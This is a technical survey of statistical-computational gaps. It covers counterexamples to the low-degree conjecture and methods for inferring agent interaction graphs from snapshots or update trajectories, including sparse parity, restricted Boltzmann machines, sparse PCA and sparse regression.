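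Gaussian elimination works despite the noise here because the original columns are short. If we ran it on the full record for a million vertices, 1% noise would leave no vertex with all its entries intact. With 50 anchors and 1,000 other vertices, the same noise leaves about 605 of the 1,000 columns intact, and these are still linearly dependent, however corrupted the others are. But 10% noise would leave only about five columns intact, so the proof covers only noise rates below some small constant. This refutes the conjecture, which applied to every fixed noise rate, but leaves open whether these graphs become hard to detect when the noise is heavier.

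Mao disclosed that OpenAI's ChatGPT models helped with the proofs. When Mao proposed early constructions based on codes, GPT 5.4 replied that the approach could not combine symmetry under relabelling with efficient decoding. Mao then looked for a difference in eigenvalues instead of decoding, an idea inspired by Jia and Vijayaraghavan's paper. Later Mao gave GPT 5.6 the idea of choosing labels without short dependencies, and several rounds of discussion led to the final construction and the rank test. GPT 6 helped reduce the running time from polynomial to linear. Mao reports independently checking and simplifying every proof. The argument is a few pages long and relies on two published theorems about codes, so other mathematicians can check it without trusting the models.

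### What survives

Some consequences of a low-degree bound have been proved. A bounded advantage does not by itself rule out every test based on a polynomial's value, but Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* that in some settings no such test works.

Their strongest result concerns a list of n bits whose planted distribution stays the same when the bits are reordered. If the advantage tends to zero for degrees up to some multiple of log n, then no test of any kind can distinguish the list from random bits once noise is added. The order of the bits carries no information, so a test can use only the number of 1s, and the low-degree averages and the noise together almost completely determine the distribution of that number.

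For a matrix of scores, one for each pair of vertices, the theorem is weaker. It covers the signed count of any fixed pattern, such as a triangle. If the advantage tends to zero up to a degree slightly above log n, the count has almost the same distribution under the null as under a noisy version of the planted distribution, so no cut-off or other function of the count can tell the two apart. The theorem does not yet cover a test based on the largest entry, or spectral methods, which would require patterns whose size grows like log n.

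The conjecture is therefore true for lists of bits and false for graphs, because it requires less symmetry of graphs. The distribution of a list must stay the same under any reordering of its entries, but the distribution of a graph need only stay the same when its vertices are relabeled, which moves whole rows of its adjacency matrix together. This weaker requirement leaves enough structure to hide a code in the graph.

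The counterexamples that meet all three conditions hide data generated by an algebraic rule. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude such structure whenever a fast algorithm can still detect it after noise is added, but nobody has found a natural condition that does this. Excluding algebraic structure would not resolve the difficulty with robust subspace recovery, so the method would need a further restriction to apply beyond independent null distributions.

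The counterexamples matter more for cryptography than for most statistics. Some cryptographers have used low-degree bounds to support the security of new schemes. Designers of such schemes choose the distribution and often give it algebraic structure. Mao notes that attackers have already used a similar trick with products to break variants of a code-based cryptosystem.

Low-degree polynomials can imitate many of the best known algorithms, and predictions based on them also have a good record in statistics. Wein lists dozens of problems in which the polynomial degree needed is consistent with the running time of the best known algorithms. The list covers variants of planted clique, community detection, sparse PCA and clustering. Because these problems resemble one another, the record supports predictions for similar problems much better than for unfamiliar ones.

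Since the refutations, *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (Choi, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) has added new results to this record. It studies networks with a Gaussian score for every pair of vertices, where the pairs in a hidden structure have a raised average. For hidden stars, paths and spanning trees, the low-degree bounds match fast tests that are as good as exhaustive search, so there is no gap. Hidden cliques do have a gap. For a clique of 60 among a million vertices, the paper's formulas guarantee a combined error of at most 10% for exhaustive search once the average rises by about 1 standard deviation, while the best of its simple fast tests needs a rise of about 10 standard deviations for the same guarantee.

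Choi and colleagues treat the low-degree conjecture only as a working hypothesis about their own models. They also explain why the obvious way of applying the code-based counterexamples to these models fails. Suppose we raised the average score of every pair that is linked in one of the counterexample graphs. About half of all pairs are linked, so the increase is either large enough to show up in the sum of all the scores or too small for any test to detect reliably, and neither case gives a fast test that beats low-degree polynomials. This argument covers only one way of applying the counterexamples, and only models with Gaussian scores whose averages are raised, so it does not rule out counterexamples for block models.

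### Evidence from other methods

Reductions, most of which start from planted clique, do not depend on the low-degree conjecture. But they must turn random instances of one problem into instances of another with almost exactly the right distribution, which is often very difficult. For example, when there are somewhat more constraints than variables, nobody has found a reduction from proving that a random set of four-variable constraints is unsatisfiable to proving the same for three-variable constraints.

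Wein also notes that reductions had not reproduced sharp thresholds by 2025. The Kesten–Stigum threshold is sharp in this sense, since it gives an exact constant and not just a power of n. Reductions mostly add indirect support for the hardness of planted clique itself, because they assume it.

For planted clique, Barak and colleagues proved that the sum-of-squares method cannot certify that a random graph has no clique of size k when k is well below √n. However, certifying that no clique exists can be harder than detecting a planted one, because it requires a proof about the particular graph. The thresholds for certification and detection coincide for planted clique, but on some other problems sum-of-squares does worse than simpler algorithms. Sum-of-squares bounds are also not independent of the low-degree method, since their proofs usually contain a low-degree bound.

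In the statistical-query model, an adversary may distort each average that the algorithm requests by about as much as chance would. A lower bound in this model rules out many algorithms at once, but it can make a problem look harder than it is. Maleki and colleagues give an example in which the task is to find a signal in noisy four-dimensional arrays with p entries along each side. Statistical-query algorithms need at least about p³ samples, while a spectral method needs about p². With p = 100, that is about a million samples instead of 10,000.

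Free-energy barriers are geometric evidence of hardness. The candidate groups of k vertices can be pictured as a landscape in which groups with more links lie lower. A local search moves downhill by exchanging a few vertices at a time, and it gets stuck if a ridge separates its starting point from the hidden clique. For planted clique, calculations suggest that such a ridge remains until k is about n^(2/3), or 10,000 in a million vertices, although fast algorithms succeed at 1,000. Searching over groups much larger than k lowers this predicted threshold to √n. The threshold therefore depends on the choice of landscape, and a ridge in one landscape does not show that the problem is hard.

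These methods can all fail on the same problem, so their agreement is weaker evidence of hardness than it may seem. For the exact equations with three bits each, low-degree polynomials, sum-of-squares, statistical queries and the free-energy approach all wrongly indicate hardness, because none of them can reproduce Gaussian elimination, which solves the equations efficiently. Their agreement is therefore little evidence against a fast algorithm that exploits hidden algebra.

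### Planted clique and block models after the refutations

None of these counterexamples is a planted clique problem or a stochastic block model. Low-degree polynomials still provably fail on planted cliques of size well below √n, and on recovery below the Kesten–Stigum threshold when the number of communities is fixed. These results are also evidence that algorithms such polynomials can approximate will fail. To conclude that all fast algorithms fail, a researcher now has to assume that the low-degree prediction holds for the particular model.

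For planted clique, that assumption is little more than the planted clique conjecture. Hirahara and Shimizu's equivalences also support the conjecture, as do three decades of failed attempts to refute it. Losing Hopkins's general principle therefore does little to weaken the case that planted clique is hard.

The evidence for hardness in block models depends more on the low-degree method, since no known reduction from planted clique gives the Kesten–Stigum threshold. Block models are symmetric and tolerate noise. Replacing a fraction ε of the entries with fresh draws from an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same density gives another block model with λ multiplied by 1−ε. Before 2025, symmetry and noise tolerance would have been a reason to trust the low-degree prediction, but Mao's graphs also have both properties.

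In a block model, once the communities are fixed, an independent coin toss decides each link, whereas in Mao's graphs an algebraic rule decides all the links before noise is added. It is plausible that polynomials lose to other fast algorithms only when those algorithms can exploit such a rule, but nobody has proved this in general.

Low-degree polynomials can also fail for other reasons. One example is guessing the community of a tree's root from the labels of its leaves. Belief propagation is fast and makes the best possible guess, but Wein reports that low-degree polynomials fail below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, even where belief propagation does better than chance. The block model is harder because the distant labels are not given, and even on trees the threshold becomes a real limit if the leaf labels are noisy enough. The example therefore does not provide an algorithm for block models,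 but it shows that polynomials can fail below the same threshold when no algebraic code is involved.

Predictions of very long running times have lost the most support. Buhai and colleagues' graphs are counterexamples to the general link between high degree and long running time, so Ding and colleagues' bound of exp(n^0.99) on recovery time now needs a separate assumption about block models. Li's exponential bounds for hidden blocks need a similar one. For five or more communities, the evidence supports the claim that polynomial-time recovery below the threshold is unlikely, but it gives much less reason to believe that recovery would take nearly exponential time.

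## What if the observer sees behaviour but not links?

An observer who sees only behaviour, such as whether each agent buys or sells on a given day, has to infer the interaction graph, which shows who responds directly to whom. Fast algorithms can do this when agents influence one another in pairs. When several agents interact jointly, or when some agents are unobserved, the known algorithms are much slower, although the number of observations needed hardly grows.

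### Snapshots of a population

Let x_i be +1 if agent i buys and −1 if it sells. A snapshot records x_i for all n agents at one moment. The standard theory assumes that snapshots are independent, as if the observer waited long enough between them for the agents' earlier states to stop affecting their later ones.

A Markov random field is a distribution over snapshots of the form

P(x) = exp(f(x)) / Z,

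where f is a weighted sum of products of the agents' states and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a product has a positive weight, snapshots in which it equals +1 are more likely. Two agents are neighbours in the interaction graph if some product with a nonzero weight contains both of them. Once we know the states of an agent's neighbours, the other agents tell us nothing more about it. The order of the field, r, is the number of agents in its largest product.

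In an Ising model r is 2, so agents interact only in pairs:

f(x) = Σ A_ij·x_i·x_j + Σ θ_i·x_i.

Here A_ij is the strength of the interaction between agents i and j, and θ_i is agent i's own bias towards buying. Given everyone else's state, agent i buys with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−2θ_i − 2 Σ A_ij·x_j)).

Correlations alone can lead the observer to infer a false link or miss a real one. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 each interact with agent 3 with strength 1 but not with each other. Their states then have a correlation of 0.58, although they are not neighbours. Adding a direct interaction of strength −0.66 between agents 1 and 2 makes them neighbours but cancels the effect of agent 3, so their correlation becomes zero.

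### Why pairwise interactions are easy

With n agents that each have up to d neighbours, an exhaustive search over every possible set of neighbours for each agent takes time of order n^d or more. Bresler (2014), in *Efficiently learning Ising models on arbitrary graphs*, reduced this to about n² for any fixed d. The proof relies on the fact that, in an Ising model, at least one of an agent's neighbours always has a detectable influence on it, even if the influence of others is masked.

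In the example with three agents, agent 1 has no correlation with agent 2 but a correlation of 0.48 with agent 3. Once the observer has found agent 3, it can also find agent 2 by looking only at the snapshots in which agent 3 buys. In those snapshots, agent 1 buys 66% of the time when agent 2 buys and 97% of the time when agent 2 sells.

Bresler's algorithm repeats this step. To find one agent's neighbours, it starts with an empty list. It then keeps adding the remaining agent that most strongly influences the chosen one when the states of those already listed are fixed, until no influence exceeds a threshold. The list may include agents that are not neighbours, but its maximum length does not depend on n, because each addition removes at least a fixed amount of uncertainty about the chosen agent's state, and a state with two values has at most one bit of uncertainty. At the end, the algorithm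 drops every agent whose influence disappears once the rest of the list is fixed.

*Learning Graphical Models Using Multiplicative Weights* (Klivans and Meka, 2017) gives an algorithm that infers links by learning to predict each agent's state from a weighted sum of all the others' states. After each snapshot, it multiplies the weights by factors that favour the agents whose states pointed to the correct prediction. The weights converge to the true interaction strengths, so those of non-neighbours decay towards zero. For n agents, processing each snapshot takes about n² steps, and the number of snapshots needed grows only like log n.

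Both guarantees involve large constants. For 1,000 agents with three neighbours each, interactions of strength 0.5 and no biases, Bresler's theorem requires a number of snapshots that itself has about 10⁴⁷ digits, because the bound is doubly exponential in the number of neighbours. Klivans and Meka's bound is about 2 × 10⁹ snapshots, multiplied by a logarithm and an unspecified constant. Santhanam and Wainwright's lower bound, which Bresler quotes, is only about three snapshots. The first two figures come from proofs that cover the worst possible graph, so the algorithms may need far fewer snapshots in practice.

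Klivans and Meka define the width λ of a model as the largest total strength of the interactions and bias acting on any one agent. Their upper bound grows by a factor of about 22,000 for each unit of width. Some of this growth is unavoidable, because the lower bound also grows exponentially, though more slowly. Strong interactions also make a simpler task hard. In *Hardness of Identity Testing for Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Potts models*, Blanca, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied an observer who has a fully specified pairwise model and only wants to know whether the snapshots came from it. If the strength of an interaction times the number of neighbours can grow faster than log n, no polynomial-time test works for every model unless NP equals RP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with errors on one side only.

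### Three agents whose pairs look independent

Bresler's algorithm needs at least one neighbour with a visible influence, but a joint interaction of three agents can hide the influence of every neighbour. Let f(x) = c·x₁x₂x₃, with c chosen so that the product x₁x₂x₃ is +1 in 90% of snapshots. Any two of the agents are then statistically independent, so neither shows a visible influence on the other.

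| | Agent 3 buys | Agent 3 sells |
|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 both buy | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Only agent 1 buys | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Only agent 2 buys | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Neither buys | 22.5% | 2.5% |

Each row adds up to 25%, so agents 1 and 2 look like two independent coin tosses. By symmetry, so does every other pair. But if we know what two of the agents did, we can predict the third with 90% accuracy. An observer who checks agents one at a time or in pairs finds no sign of a link, and Bresler's algorithm stops with an empty list.

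The observer can find the interaction by computing the product for every set of three agents, of which there are about 166 million among 1,000 agents. With 100 snapshots, the product for the right set averages 0.8. The averages for the wrong sets are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and even the largest is unlikely to exceed 0.6. The search takes a modern computer less than a second.

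The same construction works for any r. The product of the r agents' states is biased, but any r−1 of the agents behave exactly like independent coin tosses. Finding the r agents is a form of sparse parity with noise. It is called "parity" because the product depends only on whether the number of sellers is even or odd.

### When r agents interact

The table compares the data and the time needed to find r agents whose product is +1 in 90% of snapshots. Each snapshot carries at most 0.53 bits of information about which set is correct, and this limit gives the minimum number of snapshots. The last column assumes a computer that checks a billion sets per second.

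| Agents n | Jointly interacting agents r | Candidate sets | Minimum snapshots | Time for exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 51 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,000 | 5 | 8 × 10¹² | 81 | 2.3 hours |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 147 | 8 million years |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 8 × 10²⁷ | 175 | 260 billion years |

These minimums are close to what an exhaustive search needs. For 1,000 agents and r = 5, 150 snapshots are enough. The right set has a product of +1 in about 135 of them, and the chance that any wrong set does so in 123 or more is at most 3%.

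*Bypassing the Noisy Parity Barrier* (Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel, 2024) gives general figures for the standard version of the problem, in which the observer knows one member of the set and has to find the other k = r−1. About k log(n/k) snapshots are enough, but the best algorithms it cites take time n^(ck), where c is at least 1/2 and less than 1. An observer who knows no member can try every agent as the known member, which multiplies the time by n.

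Algorithms can beat exhaustive search by splitting the set in half. If the product of four agents is biased, the product of two tends to agree with the product of the other two. The observer can compute all roughly n²/2 products of pairs and look for two that agree unusually often. Finding one correlated pair among m columns of coin tosses is called the light bulb problem. Klivans and Meka cite an algorithm by Valiant that solves it in about m^1.62 steps. For a set of r agents, m is close to n^(r/2), so the search takes about n^(0.81r) steps.

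For a general Markov random field of order r, Klivans and Meka extend their prediction method by treating every product of up to r−1 agents as an additional agent. The number of snapshots needed still grows only like log n, but processing each one takes about n^r steps. With 1,000 agents and r = 5, the method has to weigh about 4 × 10¹⁰ products of four other agents for each agent.

For any fixed r, n^r counts as polynomial time, so a gap between what the data determine and what polynomial-time algorithms can find exists only when r grows with n. For a fixed r, the exponent still makes the computation impractical, and researchers conjecture that the exponent has to grow in proportion to r.

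### How good is the evidence that sparse parity is hard?

In *Structure learning of antiferromagnetic Ising models*, Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah (2014) proved a lower bound for statistical algorithms, which are close relatives of the statistical-query algorithms described earlier. These algorithms access the snapshots only through yes-or-no queries, each answered from a fresh random snapshot. They need at least about n^(r/2) steps to find a joint interaction of r agents, because the distributions for two different candidate sets are exactly uncorrelated, so no query can provide evidence about many candidates at once.

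That bound is weaker evidence of hardness than it seems, because the distributions are uncorrelated however large c is. When c is very large, there is almost no noise, and Gaussian elimination finds the set quickly from slightly more than n snapshots. The main evidence for hardness is that many attempts to solve the noisy version have failed, and computer scientists have long studied that version as a problem in its own right.

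A joint interaction is hard to find only if smaller subsets of its members show no dependence, as in a parity, where they are exactly independent. Suppose instead that agent 3 buys exactly when agents 1 and 2 both buy. This rule also involves three agents, but agent 3 now has a correlation of 0.58 with each of the other two, which an observer of pairs would quickly notice. Much weaker correlations can be detected too. Among the 499,500 pairs that 1,000 agents form, a single pair with a correlation of 0.05 stands out after about 15,000 snapshots.

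The assumption of independent snapshots is also doubtful when interactions are strong. Gaitonde and colleagues point out that generating even one snapshot from some Markov random fields is computationally hard unless NP equals RP, so a real population might never reach the distribution the theory assumes. They use a record of successive changes instead, which avoids the parity barrier.

### Agents the observer cannot see

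So far the observer has seen every agent. If some are hidden, a population with only pairwise interactions can appear to have interactions among three or more agents. The simplest pairwise models with hidden agents are restricted Boltzmann machines, in which every interaction joins one observed agent to one hidden agent.

*Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines via Influence Maximization* (Bresler, Koehler and Moitra, 2018) proved that hidden agents can reproduce any joint interaction. The following example uses the same method to produce a parity of three observed agents.

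1. Connect a hidden agent with a bias of 1 to all three observed agents, each with strength 1. When we average over the hidden agent's state, the observed agents acquire a joint interaction of strength −0.25. They also acquire unwanted pairwise interactions and biases, all of strength 0.41.
2. For each pair of observed agents, add a hidden agent with no bias that interacts with one of them with strength 0.73 and with the other with strength −0.73. This creates a pairwise interaction of −0.41, which cancels the unwanted one.
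3. Give each observed agent a bias of −0.41 to cancel the remaining unwanted term.

The product of the three observed states is now −1 in 62% of snapshots, and every pair looks independent. The seven agents interact only in pairs, and an observer who saw them all could use the fast algorithms, but one who sees only these three faces a parity problem. In general, the construction starts with the products of the most states and then corrects the products of fewer states, using hidden agents with fewer and fewer links.

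A fast learner for restricted Boltzmann machines would therefore solve sparse parity with noise. If sparse parity takes time n^(ck) for some constant c above zero, then the exponent in the time needed to learn a restricted Boltzmann machine must also grow in proportion to the number of links per hidden agent. This holds even if the number of hidden agents stays fixed as n grows. It also holds for a learner that ignores the graph and only describes the distribution of the observed states.

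Influences cannot cancel as they do in the example if all interactions make agents more alike and all biases point the same way. For such systems, Bresler, Koehler and Moitra give an algorithm that takes about n² steps and needs a number of snapshots that grows like log n, if each agent has a limited number of links and the strengths lie within fixed limits. A population in which agents only imitate one another is therefore much easier to map than one in which some agents do the opposite of others.

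Even unlimited computing time would not always reveal the hidden agents. Suppose two observed agents share two hidden neighbours. One hidden agent makes the observed agents more alike, and the other makes them less alike by the same amount. These effects cancel, so the observed agents behave exactly like two agents with no connections. At most, an observer can hope to recover the pattern of interactions that the hidden agents induce among the observed ones.

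An older hardness result uses a weaker assumption but much more complicated systems. As Bresler, Koehler and Moitra describe it, Bogdanov, Mossel and Vadhan showed that a network with hidden agents can simulate any logical circuit, so that the observed states form a random input that the circuit accepts. Learning such systems is hard unless NP equals RP. The construction needs at least one hidden agent for each gate, and the hidden agents interact with one another.

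*Learning to Sample from Censored Markov Random Fields* (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2021) aims only to generate new snapshots that resemble the real ones. A polynomial-time algorithm can do this whichever agents are hidden, if interactions are weak enough that the maximum interaction strength times the maximum number of neighbours is below 1/2. For any fixed fraction ε, the generated snapshots can be matched with real ones so that, on average, only about εn of the n agents differ. With 1,000 agents and ε = 0.01, that is about 10 agents.

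Making the error a vanishing fraction of n appears to be much harder. A fast algorithm that achieved this would also solve sparse parity with noise. Moitra and colleagues show that an exponential-time algorithm can reach high accuracy from a polynomial number of snapshots for every pairwise system, however strong its interactions. The snapshots therefore contain enough information, and the obstacle is computational.

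### Worst-case and typical-case results

These results differ in which systems they cover and what they assume.

| Result | Systems and data covered | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise interactions are easy to learn (Bresler; Klivans and Meka) | Worst case: every graph within the stated limits | None |
| A parity of r agents is hard to find | Typical case: random snapshots and a random set of agents | Sparse parity with noise is hard |
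| Hidden agents with few links make learning hard (Bresler, Koehler and Moitra) | Typical snapshots from specially built systems | Sparse parity with noise is hard |
| Hidden circuits make learning hard (Bogdanov, Mossel and Vadhan) | Worst case: some circuits | NP and RP differ |
| Testing a given model is hard when interactions are strong (Blanca and colleagues) | Worst case: some pairwise models | NP and RP differ |

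Sparse parity is equally hard whether the set of agents is chosen by an adversary or at random, since an observer can turn any set into a random one by shuffling the agents' names. But this hardness applies to typical snapshots from a population that contains a parity, and does not imply that a typical population contains one. If the weights in f were drawn at random for all products, including pairs, many pairs would be correlated and the observer could start from those correlations.

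### A hidden group with correlated actions

An observer of behaviour may also want to find a group, as in planted clique, instead of the whole graph. Suppose each agent's action is now a number, such as the amount it buys, with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the null distribution, all actions are independent. Under the planted distribution, the actions of k agents share a small common component. If we add the members' actions and divide by √k, the result has variance 1+θ instead of 1. Finding the group is a case of sparse PCA, with the members' combined action as the hidden direction of high variance.

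A simple calculation shows why fast algorithms need more data. If θ is 1 and the group has 500 members, the correlation between any two of them is about θ/k, or 0.002. Estimating a correlation from N snapshots gives an error of about 1/√N, so individual correlations are detectable only when N is around k², or 250,000. An observer who could test every group of 500 would instead measure the variance of the sum over all members, which the correlations double. A few dozen snapshots would be enough to detect the doubling in a group chosen in advance. Searching through all possible groups raises the requirement to about k log(n/k), which is 3,800 for a million agents. The 250,000 and 3,800 figures both ignore constant factors, and the first also ignores a logarithmic factor.

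Ordinary PCA needs about n snapshots whatever the group's size, so it needs fewer than pairwise correlations do when k is larger than √n. The conjectured threshold for fast algorithms is therefore the smaller of k² and n, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

In *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, Berthet and Rigollet supported this conjecture with a reduction from planted clique. In its simplest form, the reduction turns a network of 2N vertices, which may contain a planted clique of 2k members, into N snapshots of N agents.

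1. Split the vertices at random into two halves. Each half receives about k of the clique's members.
2. Make a table with a row for each vertex in one half and a column for each vertex in the other. Enter +1 for a link and −1 for no link, and ignore all links within a half.
3. For each row, toss a coin and reverse all the signs in the row if it lands tails.
4. Treat each row as a snapshot and each column as an agent.

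If the network has no planted clique, every entry is an independent coin toss, so the agents act independently. If it has one, about k rows belong to clique members. In each of those rows, the k agents that represent the other clique members all have the same sign, and in all other rows they act independently. Without the coin tosses in step 3, these agents would have +1 slightly more often than −1, and the observer could look for raised averages instead of correlations.

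The group now acts in unison in a fraction k/N of the snapshots, so each pair of members has a correlation of k/N. This correlation is smaller than the error of 1/√N exactly when k is below √N, which matches the barrier for planted clique. The variance of the group's combined action rises by about k²/N. With a million snapshots and k = 500, each pair has a correlation of 0.0005, compared with an error of 0.001, and the variance rises from 1 to 1.25. If all the agents were independent, the highest variance of any group of 500 would be about 1.13, so exhaustive search would detect the group.

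A fast detector for such groups would also detect planted cliques. If k is a power of N between N^(1/3) and N^(1/2), exhaustive search succeeds, but a polynomial-time test would refute the planted clique conjecture. This reduction produces snapshots of +1s and −1s with rare moments of unison, so on its own it rules out only fast methods that must work for a broad class of distributions. A fast algorithm designed for Gaussian data might still succeed on such data. Later reductions, some from variants of planted clique, address that case.

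### Which agents drive a given agent?

A more specific problem is sparse linear regression, in which an observer wants to predict one agent's action from those of n others, when only k of them matter and their effect is a weighted sum plus noise. The n others' actions may be correlated in an unknown way. *Computational-Statistical Gaps for Improper Learning in Sparse Linear Regression* (Buhai, Ding and Tiegel, 2024) gives evidence for a gap here too. An exhaustive search succeeds with about k log(n/k) snapshots, but fast algorithms probably need about k², or n if that is smaller. For n = 10,000 and k = 50, these figures are about 265 and 2,500. Without further assumptions, no known fast algorithm succeeds with many fewer than n snapshots, which is 10,000 in this example.

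Their reduction starts from a version of sparse PCA in which the variance in the hidden direction is lower than normal. In the extreme case the variance is zero, so some weighted sum of k+1 agents' actions is always zero, and each of these agents' actions is an exact weighted sum of the other k. If the observer knows one member of this group, a regression algorithm can try to predict that agent's actions from those of all the others. The observer can then tell from the size of the predictions whether a hidden group exists. Accurate predictions must vary about as much as the agent's real actions if there is a group, but must stay close to zero if there is none, because the other agents' actions then contain no information about that agent's.

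The test does not depend on which agents the algorithm used. The result therefore covers algorithms that base their predictions on all n agents, whereas earlier hardness results for general algorithms required the answer to involve only a few agents. The result also covers typical data, since the actions are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution.

The bound is tight for these examples, because a standard method called LASSO solves them with about k² log n snapshots. LASSO minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. Evidence that fast algorithms need more than k² snapshots would have to come from a different construction.

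These examples are hard because k agents almost completely determine another agent's action. This can't happen in an Ising model of limited width, because each agent keeps some chance of buying and of selling whatever the others do. Klivans and Meka's method relies on this randomness to find an agent's neighbours from a number of snapshots that grows only like log n.

The evidence that sparse regression is hard is weaker than for ordinary sparse PCA, because it is not derived from the hardness of planted clique. The known reduction from a variant of planted clique produces only a slight drop in variance, while Buhai, Ding and Tiegel need the variance to fall nearly to zero. They instead support their starting assumption with low-degree and statistical-query bounds. As stated, the assumption predicts a running time exponential in a power of k, and the refutations of the low-degree conjecture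 weakened predictions of this kind most. The weaker claim that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds with far fewer than k² snapshots is more plausible, since it needs only a polynomial-time version of the assumption.

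## Which extra observations make the hard cases easy?

The evidence that joint interactions are hard to find applies to independent snapshots. An observer who records each agent's choices as they happen can find the same interactions with a fast algorithm, so the hardness depends on both the structure and the form of the data. Similarly, knowing a few members can make a small planted clique easy to find, and observing a second network can reveal communities below the Kesten–Stigum threshold. But some records are consistent with several interaction graphs, and no amount of computation can determine which one is correct from those records alone.

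### Recording each update

Glauber dynamics is a simple model of a population that changes over time. At each step, one randomly chosen agent draws a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current states of its neighbours in the interaction graph. Suppose three agents each buy (+1) or sell (−1), and the product of their states is +1 in 90% of snapshots. When agent 1 updates, it buys with probability 0.9 if agents 2 and 3 are both buying or both selling, and with probability 0.1 if they differ. Economists use the same process to model people who usually choose the best response to what their contacts are doing.

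Observations taken far apart in a long run of the process are nearly independent snapshots. Gaitonde and colleagues use the updates in between. For n agents, their algorithm recovers the interaction graph from about n log n updates, or about log n per agent, and takes about n² log n steps. The known algorithms for snapshots have running times in which the exponent of n grows in proportion to r, the number of agents that interact jointly, whereas with a trajectory r affects only the constant factors. For 1,000 agents, n² log n is about 7 million, while there are 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten agents.

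This is consistent with the conjecture that sparse parity with noise is hard, because the conjecture concerns independent snapshots. Once the algorithm has found the graph, logistic regression quickly recovers the interaction strengths, since it only has to consider each agent's few neighbours.

### Comparing choices before and after a change

To test whether agents i and j are neighbours, the algorithm looks for short periods in which i updates twice, then j updates once, then i updates twice more. If the period is short enough, i's other neighbours probably do not update during it. Any change in i's probability of buying, from p₁ before j's update to p₂ after it, is then due to j.

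For pairwise interactions, Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah had already proposed a test that needs only one choice by i before j's update and one after. The test works because j always influences i in the same direction. With three-way interactions, the direction can vary. In the example, agent 1 tends to copy agent 2 while agent 3 is buying and to do the opposite while agent 3 is selling, so agent 2's average effect on agent 1 is zero. Gaitonde and colleagues prove, in a slightly idealised setting, that no test based on one choice by i for each state of j can find every such link, even with unlimited data.

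Squaring the difference between p₁ and p₂ removes its sign, but estimating the square takes two choices. For example, one toss per trial cannot distinguish a fair coin from a coin whose probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 before each trial, because both give heads half the time. With two tosses per trial, the results match in 1/2 of trials for the fair coin and 2/3 for the other.

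Let Y₁ and Y₂ be 1 if agent i buys at its two updates before j's, and 0 if it sells, and let Y₃ and Y₄ record its two choices afterwards. The algorithm computes

Z = Y₁Y₂ − 2Y₁Y₃ + Y₃Y₄,

whose average is p₁² − 2p₁p₂ + p₂² = (p₁ − p₂)². The middle term uses Y₁ instead of Y₂ because j may react to i's second choice, so Y₂ carries information about whether j will change. By the time j updates, i's second choice has already replaced its first.

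In the example, (p₁ − p₂)² is 0.64 when agent 2 changes its state and zero otherwise. Agent 2 changes in 18% of its updates, so Z averages about 0.115 for a linked pair and zero for an unlinked one. These figures are the same for a parity of any number of agents, since a change by any member reverses the preferences of all the others. In other joint interactions, j may have no influence on i for some states of the remaining neighbours. The proof shows that those neighbours vary enough for the influence to be visible in a fixed fraction of the periods.

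### The cost in data

The guarantee has very large constants. For a single three-way interaction among 1,000 agents, the proof ensures a 99% chance of success only after about 10⁴⁷ updates per agent.

A less cautious but more useful estimate is nearly 2 billion updates per agent. About 6,000 periods per pair are enough to distinguish an average of 0.115 from noise across all pairs. If each period lasts at most a tenth of the average time between an agent's updates, to limit interference from other neighbours, only about one in 300,000 of agent i's updates begins the right pattern. Longer periods would be easier to find but would allow more interference.

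For three-way interactions, exhaustive search is better because it needs only about 100 snapshots and takes less than a second. Observing the trajectory is better for larger r, where exhaustive search is impractical. Gaitonde and colleagues report that their algorithm solved sparse parity problems of moderate size in reasonable time, while Klivans and Meka's algorithm, which uses snapshots, could not recover the graph even approximately.

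Other methods have had more trouble with large interactions. *A Generative Model for Higher-Order Network Dynamics* (2026) reports that, in simulated trajectories, three-node interactions remained easy to detect as the network grew, but four- and five-node interactions were barely detectable.

### What the algorithm assumes

The guarantee for trajectories depends on four assumptions:

- The observer knows which agent updated and when, even if the agent kept its old state.
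- Agents update one at a time, at moments that do not depend on anyone's state. Some may update more often than others.
- Each agent follows a fixed rule that depends only on its neighbours' current states, so it has no memory.
- Each agent has a limited number of neighbours, the total influence on it is limited, and no interaction is too weak to notice.

If agents have memory, the test can report links that do not exist. Suppose agent i ignores everyone else, repeats its last choice half the time, and tosses a coin otherwise. Its consecutive choices then agree more often than choices two steps apart. Z compares the consecutive pairs (Y₁, Y₂) and (Y₃, Y₄) with the pair (Y₁, Y₃), which is two steps apart, so it averages 0.125, slightly more than for the real three-way interaction. A rule that drifts over time also makes p₁ and p₂ differ without any influence from j.

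The first assumption is often unrealistic. A shop may know what a customer bought, but not when the customer considered switching brands and decided against it. *Better Models and Algorithms for Learning Ising Models from Dynamics* (Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel, 2025) removes this assumption for pairwise interactions. Its algorithm uses only actual changes of state and still takes about n² log n steps when the number of neighbours is bounded. It also works for some other update rules, including a form of the Metropolis process.

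Working from changes alone is harder because an agent that does not change may have had no opportunity to, may have preferred its current state, or may have kept it by chance. The algorithm compares two sequences of changes within a short period. In one, i switches and switches back, then j does the same. In the other, j switches, i switches and switches back, and then j switches back. If the agents are not neighbours, the two sequences are equally likely. If they are neighbours, the probability of i's two switches depends on j's state, which differs between the sequences. An agent that buys with probability p switches and switches back with probability proportional to p(1−p). If i buys with probability 0.88 while j buys and 0.5 while j sells, p(1−p) is 0.106 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

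This comparison fails when j's change turns p into 1−p, because p(1−p) then stays the same. In a pairwise model, that happens consistently only if two agents with no biases are linked to each other and nobody else. The algorithm finds such isolated pairs from ordinary correlations. In a parity of three or more agents, however, every member's change turns p into 1−p, and pairs of members are uncorrelated. A method for joint interactions that uses only changes of state would therefore need a different statistic.

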